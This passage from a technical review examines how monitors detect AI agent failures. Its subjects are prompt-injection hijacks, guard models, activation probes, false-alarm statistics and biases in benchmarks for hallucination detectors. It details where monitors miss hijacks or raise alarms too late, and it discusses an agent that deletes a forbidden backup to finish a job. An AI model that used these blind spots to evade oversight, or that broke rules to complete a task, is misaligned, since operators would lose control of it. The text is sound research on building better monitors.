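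With reasoning switched on, the share fell to 0.62, and the proportion of starting points with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28%. Resampling could then catch some hijacks, though most starting points still led to the same outcome every time. The 0.62 also limits any monitor that reads only the context when the injection arrives, because the remaining variation depends on reasoning the agent hasn't written yet. In the banking tasks, the text written by halfway through the reasoning accounted for 55% of that remaining variation.

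Studies conflict on whether entropy rises during a hijack. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found higher entropy in hijacked banking runs than in runs that kept to the user's task. But entropy was similar in the two groups at first and diverged only later, while the agents usually obeyed the injection almost at once, so the warning may come after the harmful action. By contrast, *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy fell steadily as an unguarded agent carried out harmful actions. Both studies used versions of Qwen2.5-14B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

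Even when a hijack lowers confidence, the drop may be too small to trigger an alarm. *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had five systems sort news articles into four topics and added text that named a false topic. Low confidence separated hijacked answers from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on four of the systems. The paper then used separate articles to set a threshold at which at most 5% of clean answers would raise an alarm. On the three systems accessed through a provider's service, this threshold missed 51% to 70% of the hijacks caused by a simple note.

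This happened because most clean answers had a probability close to 1. A hijacked answer with a probability of 0.80 is below most clean answers, which gives a high AUROC. But the threshold has to be set among the least confident clean answers, at 0.62 to 0.70 in this test, so an answer at 0.80 passes.

As with a robot that smoothly does the wrong task, a more direct check would compare the action with what the user asked for. An agent asked to summarise a web page has no reason to delete a file, however confident it is.

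### A rule broken to finish the job

The third agent may be right about everything its confidence measures, since deleting the backup frees the space and the job finishes. Repeated samples, and even a second model with the same goal, may all produce the same solution. A predictor of task failure might even give a lower chance of failure after the deletion. Uncertainty would rise if the model split its probability between obeying the rule and finishing the job, but an agent can break a rule without such a split.

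The model might still correctly answer yes if asked whether deleting the backup breaks a rule, but token probabilities and resampling don't test for this. An operator could instead use a constraint, such as a permission system that blocks any deletion in the backup folder. Another option is a monitor that reads the rule together with the proposed action. The operator would have to check that the monitor uses the rule, since Sadhu and colleagues found a guard model that kept flagging a violation after they had removed the relevant rule.

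### Guard models that read the transcript

Most guard models, which screen another model's inputs or outputs, are language models. Before a tool call runs, the guard in *ToolSafe* reads the user's request, the history of the run and the call the agent proposes. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

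Training this guard requires all three labels for every step. Mou and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled steps, using a reward that starts at 1 and drops by 1/3 for each wrong judgement. When they rewarded only the safety judgement, the guard had a lower F1 and more false positives.

A general model can act as a guard without new labels, but it may raise too many alarms. On 1,220 AgentDojo steps, GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe ones, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. The trained guard caught 89% of the unsafe steps and flagged about 7% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard, which was built to moderate conversations, caught 85% of the unsafe steps in a collection of malicious user requests but under 2% of those in AgentDojo. The trained guard's highest F1, 0.95, was on a benchmark that had also supplied some of its training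 data, so its F1 of 0.86 on AgentDojo is a better guide to how it would perform in new settings.

The system's response to an alarm also affects how often the agent completes the user's tasks. Without a guard, attackers achieved their goal against a GPT-4o agent in 56% of AgentDojo tests, and the agent completed 27% of the user's tasks. Stopping the run at each alarm cut the attackers' success to 1%, but the agent's task completion fell to 21%. When the agent instead received the guard's analysis and could choose another action, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and task completion rose to 43%.

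In *PROACT-Agent*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to find the first point at which a run should stop. They took openings of increasing length from each run, had a committee of language models label each one safe or unsafe, used another model to settle disagreements, and discarded everything after the first unsafe point. This produced 155,780 labelled openings in English and Chinese.

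After training on two data sources, the guard had an F1 of 0.915 on two others, compared with 0.723 for the *ToolSafe* guard, which had no training on the new data. The first guard identified the labelled stopping point exactly in 91% of the unsafe runs. These figures measure agreement with a committee of models, and the team made no systematic comparison with human judgements of where a run becomes unsafe.

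The AgentDojo test is stronger evidence, because the benchmark itself checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. In 10,439 tests of a Qwen3 agent with 32 billion parameters, the guard reduced successful attacks from 20.8% to 0.4%. It also wrongly stopped 7 of 97 runs that contained no attack. This guard runs after a tool returns its result and before the agent's next step, so it can't undo that tool call.

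The guard stopped 99% of the runs that the labels counted as unsafe, although only a fifth of the attacks would have succeeded without it. Many of the stopped agents would probably have ignored the injection. Those alarms are false only if the guard is meant to detect agents about to follow an injection, rather than the injected text itself.

### Probes for high-stakes and harmful requests

Running a second language model on every interaction takes a lot of compute, so engineers also train probes on the activations the first model has already computed. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations, such as those involving medical advice, in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. The probes flag these conversations whether or not the model has made an error.

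The labels are easy to produce because they describe the text, not whether an answer was right. GPT-4o wrote high-stakes and low-stakes messages and rated them from 1 to 10, and the experimenters removed those with middling or uncertain ratings. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, which came from other sources and included medical notes and conversations with tool use. People checked a sample of these labels and mostly agreed with them.

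The best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development data. On the test data, with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language-model monitor caught 55% but used up to a million times as much compute. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a language model. This combination did better than either one alone.

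Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution shifts that caused trouble during development. Security experts labelled short attack requests and harmless requests that resembled them, and the team added synthetic conversations and ordinary user traffic. Most of the probes were trained without long prompts, because training on them cost 22 times as much.

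The table compares four of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the experimenters prompted to classify the same requests.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
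| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because it dilutes the signal. A 100-token harmful request makes up 10% of a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.01% of a million-token prompt. Using the highest token scores avoids this dilution, but long prompts contain many more harmless tokens that could score highly. The selected probe averages scores over short windows and uses the highest average, which largely fixes both problems. It still missed about three times as many attacks when the harmful purpose emerged over several turns.

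Sending about 8% of requests on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. Attackers who adapt to a monitor make both probes and guard models less effective. The Gemini probes also read only the input, so they couldn't detect the agent that misread a file name or the one that deleted a backup.

### Why false alarms multiply

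The highest-score probe's false alarms on long prompts have the same cause as those of a critic that checks an agent at every step: each check is another chance for one. If a monitor raises a false alarm on a safe step with probability p, it stays quiet on that step with probability 1 − p. Over n independent steps, it stays quiet throughout with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

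With p = 0.05 and ten steps, this gives the 40% mentioned earlier (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.599). With 20 steps it is 64%.

The steps of a real run are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits on the false-alarm rate for a whole run that hold however its steps are related. With a 5% rate at each of ten steps, the rate for the whole run is still 5% if the same runs trigger an alarm at every step, and 50% if no run triggers more than one alarm. The step-level rate therefore doesn't determine how often a safe run will be interrupted.

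To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% over ten independent steps, an operator could raise the threshold until the rate per step is about 0.5%. A better way is to set the threshold using the highest score from each safe run, which accounts for the number of steps and how their scores are related.

### Why a 5% threshold needs 59 safe cases

When an operator sets a threshold from a sample of safe cases, the scores in that sample may happen to be unusually low. Suppose the operator collects m independent safe cases and sets the threshold at their highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. The operator wants to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

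Imagine the scores of all possible safe cases in order, and call the top 5% the danger zone. If at least one of the m cases falls in the danger zone, the threshold is inside it too, and at most 5% of new safe cases can score higher. The threshold is too low only if all m cases miss the zone. Each misses it with probability 0.95, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. The operator needs:

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which means m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

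The operator needs at least 59 cases, because the risk is 5.1% with 58 and 4.8% with 59. A 10% rate needs 29 cases by the same argument. With more cases, the operator can choose a less strict threshold, such as the second-highest score, which requires 93 cases for a 5% rate.

The cases must be independent, so 59 steps from one run don't count. They must also come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will be used on. The calculation involves only safe cases, so a monitor with a certified threshold may still miss every unsafe one.

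### An audit of activation monitors

Gao applied these requirements to activation monitors in four settings. The first used high-stakes inputs from the study by McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, the monitor predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The third and fourth involved agents on AgentDojo and on ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks in business software. In each, Gao compared a probe with a monitor that used only the visible text, and with a combination of the two. Gao set the thresholds on separate safe cases, with 95% confidence, and kept them fixed during the test.

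On AgentDojo, the monitor read a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations just after the agent received a tool result containing an injection, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe one. Of the 82 cases with usable attempts, 75 had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, so 31 had both.

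The table gives the share of positive cases each monitor caught at the two thresholds, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets. In the refusal setting, a positive case is a request the model refused.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
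| | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
| | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| | Activations, average over tokens | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 10.5% (0%) |

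The probe with the AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% threshold. The two results differ partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 can catch nothing even when the units match. If 8% of safe outputs score above every unsafe one and the other 92% score below every unsafe one, a random unsafe output scores higher than a random safe one 92% of the time. Any threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate then falls within the top 8% of safe outputs, so it catches no unsafe ones.

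At the 10% threshold, the other AgentDojo monitors caught more than half of the unsafe cases, but their false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%, about twice the intended rate. If the cases used to set the last-token probe's threshold had resembled the test cases, the chance of so many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the threshold evidently didn't transfer between them.

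Adding activations to the text monitor did help in the first two settings. At the 5% threshold, it raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes inputs (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). Some refusal requests had appeared in the training data, but without them the gain was still 8 points. At the 10% threshold the gains were smaller, and the high-stakes gain could be due to chance. The high-stakes thresholds were also stricter than necessary, with false-alarm rates below 1% at the 5% setting, because Gao had only 69 safe cases to set them and had to use the highest score.

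On the business-software tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for setting a threshold. That is too few even for a 10% false-alarm rate, so the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

Another experiment with refusals shows that the monitor with the higher AUROC can catch fewer cases at the threshold in use. Gao retrained the probe to separate cases well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao did this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% threshold did much worse than the original.

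### How far the audit's results reach

The AgentDojo sample is small. It had 38 unsafe cases, and Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40, so the evidence is insufficient by the audit's own standard. None of the 38 was caught, but the true detection rate could be as high as about 9%, which would still be poor. Sample size also does not easily explain the excess false alarms, since the 95% interval for the last-token probe's 18.7% false-alarm rate runs from 10.6% to 29.3%.

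The audit doesn't show that activation monitors fail in general, because it tested only one agent model, with 7 billion parameters, using probes on one layer and one kind of attack. At the 5% threshold, every correct alarm came from the Slack tasks. Grouping ten attempts into one case also makes the test harder than monitoring a single run. When Gao used only the first attempt at each task and set new thresholds, the text monitor caught 36% of unsafe cases at the 5% threshold and the combination caught 14%, but this left only 14 unsafe cases.

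### What activations can add to a transcript

Gao also proves a limit on how much information activations can contain. When a model with fixed weights reads a transcript O, its activations A are the result of a calculation on that transcript, A = f(O). If a rule h raises an alarm based on the activations, then h(f(O)) is a rule that raises the same alarm based on the transcript. In the notation of information theory, where Y is whether the agent will do something unsafe:

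I(Y; A | O) = 0

Once the transcript is known, the activations add no information about Y, just as the sum of two numbers adds no information if you already know both numbers. An unrestricted reader of the transcript could in principle do as well as any probe, for example by running a copy of the model on it.

Real readers are limited in what they can compute, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could train a text classifier to reproduce f. A probe can beat a practical text monitor because the model has already done the hard part of the computation, as may have happened with the high-stakes inputs and the refusals. But beating the monitor doesn't show that the probe has found an intention hidden from every possible reader. The limit also holds only if the reader has everything the model read. If a monitor can't see the system prompt or the agent's earlier reasoning, the activations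 may contain information it lacks.

The practical advantage of a probe is that it needs little extra computation. Recording the activations of the 7-billion-parameter agent added no measurable delay to a single request, whereas Gao's text monitor for AgentDojo relied partly on forecasts from a separate 14-billion-parameter model.

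## How apparent transfer arises, and the controls that expose it

Claims that an error signal transfers from perception to language usually rest on an argument like this:

1. The signal detects errors made by perception models.
2. After some adaptation, it gets a high AUROC on a benchmark of right and wrong answers from a language model.
3. It therefore detects falsehood.
4. It will therefore detect falsehood in deployment.

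Liu and colleagues, for example, compared the scores of correct and hallucinated responses and concluded that measures for detecting unfamiliar images "transfer well to the hallucination detection setting". Any step of the argument can fail, and there is a control to test each one.

The evidence from perception is often weaker than it seems, because many of the signals were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. The control is to compare each signal with softmax confidence at detecting the same model's errors. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, no method consistently outperformed softmax confidence.

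A high AUROC on a language benchmark can also be misleading, because the test data may overlap with the training data or the labels may be wrong.

### Test questions the detector has already seen

Researchers often have a model answer each question several times and then divide the answers at random between training and test data. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, calculated how much overlap this creates. With ten answers per question and 75% of the answers used for training, a question stays on one side only if all ten answers land there:

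P(question on both sides) = 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ = 0.944

When a dataset is split by answer, answers to the same question can land in both the training and test sets. A detector can then learn which questions the model usually gets wrong and recognise them in the test. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect by comparing this split with one that kept all the answers to a question together. They tested HARP, an existing detector that reads the last layer's activations, and their own detector, LOTUS, which compresses activations from nine layers. Splitting by answer raised the AUROC in all 16 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.13. For HARP on questions from real Google searches, the AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.810. The code released with HARP splits by answer.

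Different questions can also overlap when they are about the same person. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses a collection with several questions about each scientist. One detector's AUROC rose from 0.730 to 0.904 when questions about the same scientist could fall on both sides of the split, though another change in the test procedure may explain part of the increase. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) studies harmful responses from 16 models that all answered the same questions, and it avoids overlap by keeping all responses to a question on one side of the split.

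Leakage can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a data set of paired examples that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe was right on only 24% of the test examples, because it gave them the labels of their near-copies in the training data. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split raised its accuracy to 56%.

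### Grading by word overlap

Experimenters with thousands of answers usually grade them automatically. A popular grader, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer. It then calculates the share of each text's words that are in that sequence and combines the two shares using the F1 formula.

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The shared sequence makes up one of the answer's six words and all of the reference, so the score is:

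F1 = 2 × (1/6) × 1 / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

Some studies count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. This correct answer falls below that threshold, while "Paris" alone scores 1. The longer answer also tends to have a lower sequence probability, so a detector based on sequence probability would flag it, and the evaluation would count the flag as a detected error even though the answer is correct.

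Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove when grading errors distort a comparison of detectors. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grading errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

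With a true AUROC of 0.80 and a and b both 0.9, the measured AUROC is 0.74. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. But if the grader and a detector both respond to length, that detector's measured AUROC can be too high or too low, and the ranking can change.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders and found that the ranking changed with the grader. Answer length was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the graders compared words or embeddings, but it came last when language models did the grading. The language-model graders also agreed best with people's ratings of 450 answers, though Santilli and colleagues warn of a similar bias if the same model both grades the answers and supplies the uncertainty score.

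*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how large the distortion can be. On the Google search questions, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral-7B was 0.852 with ROUGE labels but 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini labels. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC of perplexity over three data sets barely changed, so the distortion depends on the model as well as the detector. In another test, duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, even though no facts changed.

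Length can also carry real information about errors. In the same study, when the prompt included five example answers and GPT-4o-mini did the grading, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Length may have predicted errors less well for Santilli and colleagues because they asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. In a study of financial questions, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found no sign that input length affected which hallucinations a detector missed. Researchers therefore need to check length in each new test, which they can do by reporting the AUROC of length alone.

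Incomplete answer keys cause another kind of grading error. Seo and colleagues give the example of a data set that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" gets marked wrong. A trained detector can then learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

### False answers written for a benchmark

Even when the labels are accurate, the false answers in a benchmark may differ from the true ones in style or source. Some benchmarks don't use a model's own mistakes. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT wrote the false answers.

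*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B. In four of them, including HaluEval, the prompt contained both a right answer and a false one. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, models wrote answers freely, and the answers were labelled afterwards.

As a control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a baseline that compares the words of the false and reference answers without using activations. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. This baseline requires the reference answer, so its success shows that a shortcut was available but not that any particular detector used it.

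Rerunning a detector on answers the model wrote itself is a more direct test. DRIFT, a probe that reads how activations change between layers, had an AUROC of 0.96 on the original HaluEval and 0.62 on the model's own answers. Some of this drop may instead occur because a model's own mistakes are harder to detect than falsehoods written by ChatGPT.

The table compares some of the detectors on HaluEval and on the two collections of freely written answers.

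| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| HaMI, a probe trained on several sampled responses | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| HaloScope, which uses unlabelled activations | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

All three detectors that did well on HaluEval fell to about chance on RAGTruth, but DRIFT and HaMI recovered on HaluBench. SAPLMA had no advantage on HaluEval, but on HaluBench it and DRIFT both averaged 0.879 across twelve models, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT.

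The HaluBench result is less certain than it appears because Hussain and Kantarcioglu give two figures for the word-comparison baseline there, 0.77 and about 0.50. If 0.77 is right, differences in wording could explain much of the probes' success. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also conclude that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their own results include 0.78 for a probe that uses the variation in activations across ten samples. The probes described earlier that use a separate reader model also did well on RAGTruth, so probes can detect unsupported statements there from activations.

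### Recognising hard questions

A detector can also respond to something that only correlates with errors, as trained confidence did when it tracked how concentrated a model's answers were. Question difficulty is a common example. A detector might score every answer to an easy question 0.2 and every answer to a hard question 0.8.

| Questions | Wrong answers | Right answers | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
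| Easy | 20 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.80 |

Within each group, all scores are equal, so the detector can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Combining the groups gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 80 × 80 = 6,400 of them. Another 3,200 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.80.

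Dubanowska and colleagues found that task type predicts hallucination in RAGTruth. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summarisation. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a detector that measures how much a model relies on the supplied text and on its own stored knowledge, scored 0.732 overall, but only 0.395, 0.636 and 0.577 within the three tasks. A probe could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly from the model's activations, so any detector that reads activations could use the same shortcut.

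The effect can be larger when error rates differ more. The three domains in *HalluScan* had hallucination rates of 93%, 74% and 2.5%. If the domains were equal in size, a score that only identified the domain would have an AUROC of 0.91 on the combined data.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty. Under this control, a detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Sharma and colleagues applied this control to answers from Qwen2.5-7B. On TruthfulQA, HARP's AUROC fell from 0.775 to 0.678, and LOTUS's fell from 0.878 to 0.821. On a collection of questions that come with a passage, neither detector's AUROC fell, so recognising hard questions can't explain their success there. The control leaves out every question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

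Seo and colleagues propose a different control, which estimates how well the question alone predicts errors and subtracts that from the detector's performance. The subtraction assumes that information about the question and information about the model contribute additively to performance.

A model can get a question wrong even when it knows the facts needed to answer it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientists, including some where it knows both relevant facts separately. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.671 on the questions where the model knew both facts, and 0.657 on all the questions. A check that could look up the facts in complete profiles of the scientists reached 0.987.

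An apparent difference in difficulty can also be partly due to chance. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, the detector missed 21.9% of each query's hallucinations on average, with a standard deviation of 17.8 percentage points across 454 queries. Each query had at most nine hallucinated answers, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 14 points even if all the queries were equally hard.

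### What geometric scores measure

Some detectors use the shape of a model's activations and need no labelled answers. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested what three such scores respond to. The hidden score measures the volume that the activations of a response's tokens span. If H is a table with one row of activations for each of m tokens:

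hidden score = ln det(H Hᵀ) / m

Matrix entropy measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

The experimenters wrote simple responses on three subjects: multiplication (such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438"), the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They then changed one property at a time and ran the text through Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives AUROCs for the strongest version of each change, combining the three subjects and using the best layer for each figure.

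| Change to the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Adds a word such as "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answers a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Stops early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three scores were much better at detecting irrelevant answers than wrong numbers. The hidden and attention scores ranked nearly all self-contradictory responses as less suspicious than correct ones. On a benchmark where many hallucinated answers are off-topic, these scores could get a high AUROC while missing most plausible falsehoods.

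Combining subjects hid a real signal in this experiment, which is the opposite of what happened in RAGTruth. The hidden score detected wrong multiplication results with an AUROC of 0.92, but it varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so it had only 0.57 overall. To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues replaced the number in each response with six nearby numbers, computed the score for each version, and measured how far the original stood out:

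normalised score = (original score − mean of the altered versions) / their standard deviation

For the smallest errors, this correction raised the hidden score's AUROC over all subjects from 0.56 to 0.96. It requires finding the answer in the response and choosing suitable alternatives, which is easy for a number but much harder for a biographical paragraph.

### Baselines that studies leave out

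A detector can look impressive because the study omits a simple baseline. For a probe, the most obvious baseline is the model's own confidence. Roy and colleagues included it, and it beat the probe on all five of their larger models. For robots, the equivalent baseline was a step counter, which predicted failure perfectly in one test.

A classifier trained on the text alone is just as important a control for detectors that read activations. Sharma and colleagues compared LOTUS with eight other detectors, none of which was a text classifier, but one of their additional tests is close to one. They trained a separate classifier on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, including the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model has processed it in context. On TruthfulQA, the classifier on the embedding layer had an AUROC of 0.823, and the one on the best later layer had 0.879. On the questions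 with passages, the figures were 0.773 and 0.890. A classifier could therefore get most of its success on TruthfulQA from the words of the answers, while the model's processing added much more on the questions with passages.

### From the benchmark to deployment

A detector that relies on a shortcut can still be useful. In the invented example, flagging every answer to a hard question catches 80% of the errors at a 20% false-alarm rate. Those rates will hold as long as the mix of questions and the error rate for each kind stay the same. Softmax confidence probably detects many image errors in a similar way, by recognising hard images.

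Some shortcuts are more likely than others to keep working in deployment. Outputs will still vary in task type and answer length, though the relationship between these features and errors may change. The HaluEval shortcut can't last, because a system with the right answer in its prompt wouldn't need a detector. If an operator used the invented detector only on hard questions, its AUROC would fall to 0.5. If most of a detector's accuracy comes from task type, the operator can flag outputs by task type without reading any activations.

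Some detectors pass several of these controls. LOTUS still had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88 across two models and two data sets when all answers to a question were kept on one side of the split and only answers to the same question were compared. Its labels came from ROUGE-L and a learned measure of similarity to the reference answer, so a bias towards short answers could still have affected the comparison.

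LOTUS also transferred between models without new labels. Sharma and colleagues used unlabelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to align one model's compressed activations with the other's. On TruthfulQA, a detector trained on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.874 on Llama, compared with 0.892 for one trained on Llama and 0.637 without the alignment. Because the questions came from the same collection, this result doesn't show transfer to a new subject.

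A detector that succeeds on one collection can fail on another. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench and tested it on the other five collections, its AUROC fell from 0.804 to between 0.48 and 0.60. To find out whether a detector will work in deployment, an operator has to label a sample of the monitored system's outputs. Testing length, plain confidence and a text classifier on the same sample, with the threshold fixed in advance, would show whether the detector adds anything to them.
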